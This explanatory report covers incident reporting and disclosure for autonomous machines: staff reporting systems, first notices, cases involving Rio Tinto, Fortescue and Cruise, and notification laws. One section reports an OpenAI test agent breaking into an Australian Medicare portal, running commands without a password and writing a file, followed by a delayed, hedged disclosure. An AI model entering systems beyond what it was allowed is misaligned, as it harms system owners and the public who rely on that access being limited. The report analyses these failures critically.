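5. Put the protection in writing. The policy states the time limit, the exclusions and who sits on the panel. It applies even if the company finds the same event in its logs first, provided the report arrives in time.
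6. Answer every report within a week, even if the answer is that nothing will change and why. Reports from people who never get an answer soon stop.
7. Test the remedy. One named person records the hazard in the risk assessment, decides how to check the repair or new instruction, and looks at the results after a month. The report stays open until then.
8. Remove any bonus, target or league table that depends on a low number of reports, including those for managers. A manager with such a target can discourage reports without ever forbidding them.

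### Checking whether people use it

The share of events that staff report is the best single measure, and it should rise or stay high. The company can estimate it from the logs every six months. It should also compare reporting across crews, and between contractors and employees. If contractors work half the hours around the trucks but send a tenth of the reports, they probably don't trust the system.

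One month without reports from a crew proves little. A crew that usually sends two reports a month will, by chance, send none in about one month out of seven. Three months in a row without a report would happen by chance only about once in 400 such periods, so somebody should find out why.

It is also a good sign when staff report their own mistakes or events that the logs missed. If almost every report concerns another department or an event that had already set off an alarm, staff may be reporting only what they could not hide.

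Organisers can test reporting more directly, without comparing two lists, by briefly cutting the link to an empty truck in a closed area. They record whether the supervisor notices and deals with the failure, then check whether it was reported by the deadline. If supervisors dealt with 20 such failures and reported 12, they reported 60 per cent, though the true rate could plausibly be from about 36 to 81 per cent. Staff should know that the company runs these tests, and nobody should face discipline over the results. Supervisors may report more because they suspect a test, so the figure is likely to be an upper limit.

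If the share is low, the company should have an outsider interview the quietest crews, then change what those crews complain about, starting with any bonus or recent punishment. Until the share rises, managers should not treat a low number of reports as a reason to give supervisors more trucks, lengthen a timeout or remove a safeguard.

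## Telling regulators and the public what happened

When a supervisor reports a failure honestly, only the operating company learns about it. Someone must then decide what to tell the regulator, the people who were near the machine, other companies with the same equipment, and the public. The first statement usually goes out before anyone has established a cause, and the people drafting it often have a reason to make the event look minor.

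### What to tell, and whom

A workable procedure is:

1. Prepare the list. For each authority that the company may have to notify, the list gives a telephone number that somebody answers at night. It also names one person on each shift who may call without asking permission.
2. Warn the people who could still be hurt. They may include neighbours. If diesel has leaked near a reservoir, the water supplier needs to know before the newspapers do.
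3. Telephone the regulator and speak to a person, then send the same facts in writing. An email to a general inbox does not count until somebody confirms having read it.
4. Put the worst known fact in the first sentence. A video or a log can support the sentence but can't replace it.
5. Say how many people were near the machine and how far away they were. "Nobody was in the vicinity" lets each reader imagine a different distance.
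6. Mark each statement as confirmed, reported or unknown. For an unknown, say who is working on it and when they expect an answer.
7. Show the draft to somebody who was there. If this would delay the notice past its deadline, send it anyway and correct it later.
8. Give the time of the next update. If an earlier statement was wrong, correct it everywhere it appeared and say what has changed.

The table shows how a first notice might mark its statements after an imaginary accident.

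| Statement | Status | Basis or next step |
|---|---|---|
| Truck 14 left the road at about 2:10 am | Confirmed | The field crew are beside it |
| Two people were on foot 300 metres away | Reported | One radio call; the gate log will confirm it by 6 am |
| The truck lost its link before it left the road | Unknown | An engineer is comparing the clocks; answer due tomorrow |
| Cause | Unknown | Next update on Friday, even if there is nothing new |

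The last two rows matter most because a notice stating only that the truck "lost its link and left the road" would suggest a cause, as the headlines about Centinela did.

### The collision on Rio Tinto's railway

Shortly after midnight on 13 May 2024, a driverless Rio Tinto train ran into stationary wagons about 80 km from Karratha in Western Australia. The company confirmed the collision and notified regulators the same day, according to Creamer Media's *Rio Tinto says an iron ore train derailed* (2024). Rio Tinto said the collision had affected 22 wagons and three locomotives. MacNamara's *Autonomous train derailment under investigation* (2024) reports that the company also said there were "no people within the vicinity of the incident".

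A day later, the Mining and Energy Union, which represents the rail crews, called this untrue. Its *Workers lucky to be alive* (2024) reported that five workers had been repairing the broken-down train and had to evacuate after a mayday call. Three days after that, the union's longer account, *A catastrophic failure of safety systems* (2024), put the number at six.

According to the union, a driverless train with 240 loaded wagons broke in two at 8:05 pm. A crew took the front part away. Around midnight, six workers were at the northern end of the remaining 222 wagons, preparing to couple them to a relief locomotive. When the mayday call came at about 12:10 am, two of them were on the train and climbed down, and the other four were within metres of it. At about 12:23, a second driverless train hit the southern end.

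Rio Tinto's trains are about 2.4 km long, so 222 wagons would stretch for roughly 2.2 km. The workers were probably that far from the impact, so whoever wrote the company's statement may have thought "vicinity" was fair. But the workers were on or beside the train that was hit. The union points out that a train can break anywhere along its length, so another crew might have been at the end that derailed. The company could have been almost as reassuring by saying that six people were working at the far end of the train, about 2 km away, and that none was hurt.

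The union believes that train controllers sent an "on-site" override to the wrong train. Rio Tinto had introduced this command to help recovery locomotives approach disabled trains, and it was meant for trains with a driver. A supervisor had to check and approve each override, so if the union is right, two people missed the error. However, the workers who gave this account were at the track, not in the control room. Rio Tinto rejected the union's claims, according to Mining Monthly's *Latest Pilbara train crash caused by "catastrophic failure"*.

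A week after the collision, Rio Tinto said its signalling, driverless system and operating procedures were safe. It had also suspended the override, according to Trains' *Australian mining railroad reopens after autonomous train collision* (2024). The union called the suspension a tacit confirmation of its account. That goes too far, because a careful company would suspend any procedure under suspicion. But Rio Tinto should have explained why it had suspended a procedure while saying its procedures were safe.

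Even the identity of the train that caused the collision is in dispute. The Office of the National Rail Safety Regulator (ONRSR), repeating an early report it had received, first said that a recovery train had reportedly hit the train it was sent to help. A week later, *Trains* was still describing a recovery train. The union says that the relief locomotive was at the northern end and that a loaded ore train hit the southern end. MacNamara reports that the moving train was carrying ore towards the port, which fits the union's version better.

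Rio Tinto's first statement, as the press quoted it, also did not mention a spill. The union says the three derailed locomotives leaked thousands of litres of diesel into a river catchment that supplies drinking water to Karratha and two other towns. It also says that in the days after the collision the company had not asked any of the six workers for a witness statement. Those workers were the people best able to correct the company's account.

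No official finding on the collision appears to be public, so the claim about the override remains neither confirmed nor refuted. By July 2024 the ATSB had decided not to pursue the collision, while the rail regulator, ONRSR, was still investigating, according to Mining Monthly's *Rio Tinto in the clear with ATSB but ONRSR still on case*. The regulation chapter of ONRSR's annual report for 2024–25 gives no outcome for that investigation. ONRSR laid charges in three investigations that year, all into other accidents, and 33 investigations were still open on 30 June 2025.

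### Is the network part of "the system"?

Two driverless trucks collided at Fortescue's Christmas Creek mine on a Monday night in February 2019, and the company confirmed the collision publicly that Friday. "This was not the result of any failure of the autonomous system," the chief executive, Elizabeth Gaines, said in a statement quoted in AMSJ's *Autonomous truck incident FMG*. According to *Not so autonomous*, people believed the collision had followed a loss of Wi-Fi.

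Whether her statement was accurate depends partly on what "the autonomous system" includes. A manufacturer has some reason to exclude the network, because the mine must ensure its own Wi-Fi meets the supplier's requirements. But Fortescue, as the operator, was responsible for both the supplier's equipment and the network. Most readers would also take "the autonomous system" to mean everything a truck needs to work without a driver.

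In a public statement, it is fairest to treat a part as belonging to the system if its failure changes what the machine does. That includes the network, the map and the traffic software.

Fortescue's statement would still be doubtful even if it excluded the network, because a dropout alone should only make a truck stop. If this one then reversed into another, something else probably went wrong too. A reader who commented on the AMSJ article similarly argued that a moving truck must have had a connection. Alternatively, every part may have worked as designed, as in the 2018 collision on a ramp. "No failure" would then be literally true but would not help anyone prevent the next collision.

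Gaines added that the company's driverless trucks had safely travelled more than 24.7 million km since 2012. Readers cannot calculate an accident rate from that distance without a count of collisions, and the distance does not explain why this truck reversed.

Fortescue did some things well. It notified the mines department, and staff heard about the collision at pre-shift meetings. It was investigating the network breakdown and promised to share details with regulators and the industry. The department said it would review the company's internal investigation before deciding whether to do more. But the press coverage contains no finding on the cause, and other mines cannot learn much from a statement that rules out "the system" without naming its parts. A more useful statement would have listed the truck's computer, its sensors, the network, the traffic software and the restart procedure,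 and shown which of them the company had checked.

### What Cruise left out

The most fully documented public case of incomplete disclosure involves a driverless taxi. On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software mistook the collision for a side impact, so the car tried to pull over, dragging her underneath it for about six metres. She survived with serious injuries.

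Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine how it had informed the authorities. The lawyers interviewed 88 people and collected more than 200,000 documents. Their *Report to the Boards of Directors* (2024) found that more than 100 employees, including senior leaders, knew about the dragging before Cruise met officials on 3 October. In those meetings Cruise played, or tried to play, a video that showed it. A poor internet connection probably prevented some officials from seeing it properly, and nobody from Cruise described the dragging aloud.

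Cruise's first written reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety agency, also left out the dragging. The company told journalists that another car had caused the collision and that its own had braked hard. Both statements were true, but when Cruise learned about the dragging, it did not correct the impression they had given. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it heard about the manoeuvre from another agency, and it suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October.

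The lawyers blamed poor leadership, mistakes in judgment and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. They also explained how this attitude led Cruise to leave out the dragging, which was what a safety regulator most needed to know about. Leaders were intent on correcting news reports that suggested the Cruise car had caused the crash, so they kept explaining who had hit the pedestrian first, which did not require mentioning the dragging.

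Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead regulators. The firm's client was Cruise, the company under investigation, so that conclusion needs caution. In November 2024, Cruise signed an agreement with the US Department of Justice in which it admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation. It paid a $500,000 fine, and prosecutors agreed to drop the charge if it kept to the terms. The admission concerns a written report and does not prove that everybody in the meetings meant to deceive. But it means that "culture" is not a complete explanation, because particular people wrote and approved the report, even if the culture made it easy to leave something out.

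Cruise also paid $1.5 million to NHTSA and $112,500 to California's utilities regulator, which brought the fines to about $2.1 million. The loss of trust harmed the company more than the fines did. Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide, its chief executive resigned, and it dismissed nine other leaders. General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi business in December 2024, citing growing competition and the time and money the business would need, so the disclosure was only one reason.

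Better technology for finding the cause would not have changed Cruise's first report, because the company already knew about the dragging and only needed someone to say so aloud.

### An email to a public inbox

On 18 June 2026, US time, an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicine for an internal test. After failing to get unpublished data from one Australian agency, it broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme, and opened files that were not public. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which reconstructs the events from emails and text messages tabled in parliament.

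| Date in Australia | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff find the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the weakness in the portal | 88 |
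| 24 September | The government tells the public | 97 |

Neither OpenAI nor the Australian government noticed the breach for the first 54 days. OpenAI found it only when it reviewed billions of earlier test and training runs. The government had not detected it at all, and the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said investigators would ask why, according to the Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

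OpenAI chose to wait the next 29 days. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts". Some checking was reasonable, because a false alarm would have wasted the agency's time. But after all that checking, the email was still cautious, saying that OpenAI had found "no evidence" that the model had accessed patients' records, personal information or credentials. OpenAI could have written a similar sentence in August and added that its review was still under way.

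OpenAI sent its email to an inbox for tips from the public and described the problem as a "security vulnerability". Staff found the email almost 36 hours later, during a daily check. The news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office and the government's cyber security coordinator. A telephone call could have shortened both delays, but OpenAI chose a poor channel and the agency then treated the message as routine.

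The email did admit that the model had made the server carry out instructions without a password, read parts of internal program files, and created a small test file. OpenAI's later public statement, as quoted in Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, was vaguer. It said that the models "took actions we did not intend" and had accessed aggregate health statistics and internal file names. The quoted portion does not mention that the agent had also written to the server.

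Ministers said the harm was small, and it seems to have been. The notice matters because no Australian law required it. OpenAI and its rival Anthropic acknowledged to parliament that they could choose whether to tell the victim, and both said they would welcome a duty to report, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

On 10 November 2026, the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of the breach. Albanese said they included mandatory reporting by AI companies, and he promised a regulator with power to impose penalties. But under the recommendation, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), the government need only "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". The government plans to introduce the legislation in 2027. It has not released the review's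 findings, so the public does not know what the reviewers learned about the government's own delay.

### What the law requires

Notification laws differ in who must report, how soon, and what happens if the report is false. The table compares four.

| Law | Who must report, and what | Deadline | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western Australia's Work Health and Safety Act 2020 | The business in charge: deaths, serious injuries and dangerous incidents | Immediately after becoming aware, by the fastest means possible | Fines; knowingly giving misleading information, including by omission, is a separate offence |
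| Article 73 of the EU AI Act | The provider of a high-risk AI system: serious incidents | 15 days after becoming aware; ten for a death; two for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Up to €7.5 million or 1 per cent of turnover for misleading answers to an authority's request |
| NHTSA's Standing General Order, as amended in June 2025 | Makers and operators of automated road vehicles: crashes | Five days for serious crashes; monthly for lesser ones | Nearly $28,000 per violation per day, up to about $139 million |
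| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Companies responsible for self-driving vehicles: safety information that the authorities require | Depends on the requirement | Up to two years in prison for false or withheld information, and longer if it contributes to a death or serious injury |

Only the first of these applies directly to a driverless mine. Article 73 will affect machinery only through the separate EU requirements due by August 2028. The American and British rules cover road vehicles, and the British government planned to bring its Act fully into force in the second half of 2027. A national rail safety law covers Rio Tinto's railway and requires immediate notice of the most serious occurrences.

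Western Australia has the strictest reporting deadline, but its Act defines a "dangerous incident" narrowly. The incident must expose somebody to a serious risk, so if a supervisor loses track of a truck for ten minutes in an empty pit, the Act probably does not require a report. The state's mining regulations add other kinds of incident, so a mine has to check both the Act and the regulations.

Article 73 deals best with uncertainty because it allows a provider to send an incomplete report first and complete it later. The provider must also inform the authorities before altering the system in any way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Article 73 would probably not have covered the OpenAI breach, because a serious incident has to involve serious harm or disruption, or a violation of fundamental rights. If a 15-day limit had applied to OpenAI from 12 August, its notice would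 have been due by 27 August, two weeks before it arrived.

When Cruise's car hit the pedestrian, NHTSA's order required a first report within one day and an update after ten. The agency has since given companies five days to report a serious crash and dropped the ten-day update. Companies may file fuller reports with the extra time, but lack of time did not cause the omission in Cruise's report, which left out something the company knew on the first morning. Dropping the update also removes a scheduled chance to correct the first report.

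The British Act deals most directly with what Cruise did. Withholding safety information that the authorities require can be an offence even if no accident follows. The person a company nominates to answer for its information can also be liable, unless they took reasonable precautions. A mining regulator could similarly require one named manager to sign each notice. But a manager facing prison may send nothing until lawyers have approved every word, so the penalty should apply to concealment and not to honest mistakes in an early report.

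### Reporting early or waiting

Early notice lets other people act. Suppose, for illustration, that 30 other mines use the same truck software, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance per day of repeating an accident. The chance of at least one repeat before the company tells them is about 8 per cent if it waits 29 days and about 0.6 per cent if it waits two. The risk grows with every day of delay and every site that has the fault.

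Companies also cannot count on controlling the news. A union contradicted Rio Tinto within a day, and a newspaper reported the Wi-Fi dropout at Christmas Creek. When someone else supplies a fact missing from the company's account, people reasonably ask what else is missing.

One argument for waiting is that early accounts are often wrong. The rail regulator's first description of the Pilbara collision probably named the wrong train, and the error was still circulating a week later. The union also changed its count from five workers to six in three days, but this did its case little harm. A mistake does the most damage when the first account sounds certain and nobody corrects it.

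Security is a better reason to delay telling the public, because describing a weakness can help an attacker, but it doesn't justify a delay in telling the owner, who needs to fix the weakness. Tony Burke, Australia's home affairs minister, said the time between finding a weakness and exploiting it had fallen from about two and a half years to about ten hours, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. If that is even roughly right, 29 days was far too long to wait.

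Lawyers may also advise silence because a victim or prosecutor can use an early admission in court. Lawmakers can reduce this risk by protecting companies that report on time, and Australia is expected to offer some such protection, HeadTopics reports. The protection should not extend to a report that leaves out a known danger. Otherwise a company could gain legal protection by filing a report like Cruise's first one.

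A regulator can also receive more notices than it can use. ONRSR received 6,180 notices in 2024–25 and opened 24 formal investigations. If companies reported every brief loss of a link by telephone, an urgent call might have to wait. Companies can report brief losses that happened with nobody nearby in a monthly summary, but they need to telephone about anything that put a person at risk.

The choice is easier once the company separates the facts from the cause. It should tell the regulator and anyone still at risk within hours, even if the notice is mostly a list of unknowns. The public should hear the confirmed facts the same day, apart from details that would help an attacker, while the explanation waits. None of the four companies needed to know the cause to say where the workers were, that the network had dropped out, that the car had dragged the pedestrian, or that the agent had entered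 the portal.

### Testing the first notice

Once the operating company has finished investigating an event, it can have an outside reviewer check the notices it sent. The reviewer lists everything employees knew when each notice went out, then marks any fact the notice omitted that a person at risk would have wanted to know. Even if 30 notices contain no such omission, the true rate of notices with omissions could plausibly be as high as about 10 per cent. The reviewer also measures the time from when the first employee knew to when a named official confirmed receipt, because a notice could be sent promptly and then sit unread for 36 hours.

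A drill can test whether a company is ready to notify the regulator of an accident. At 2 am on a Sunday, the organisers give the duty manager the records of an imaginary collision, including a radio recording that shows two people were working near the truck. The manager has an hour to write the first notice and reach the regulator's night number, where an official has agreed to take a test call. Someone who knows nothing about the exercise then reads the notice and answers three questions: what is the worst thing that happened, was anybody in danger, and what does the company not yet know?

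The company fails the test if the reader gets any answer wrong or if nobody answers the phone. It should then check its real notices for the same gap and send corrections to everyone who received those notices. Until it passes, someone who works neither in public relations nor for the site manager should write the first notice.
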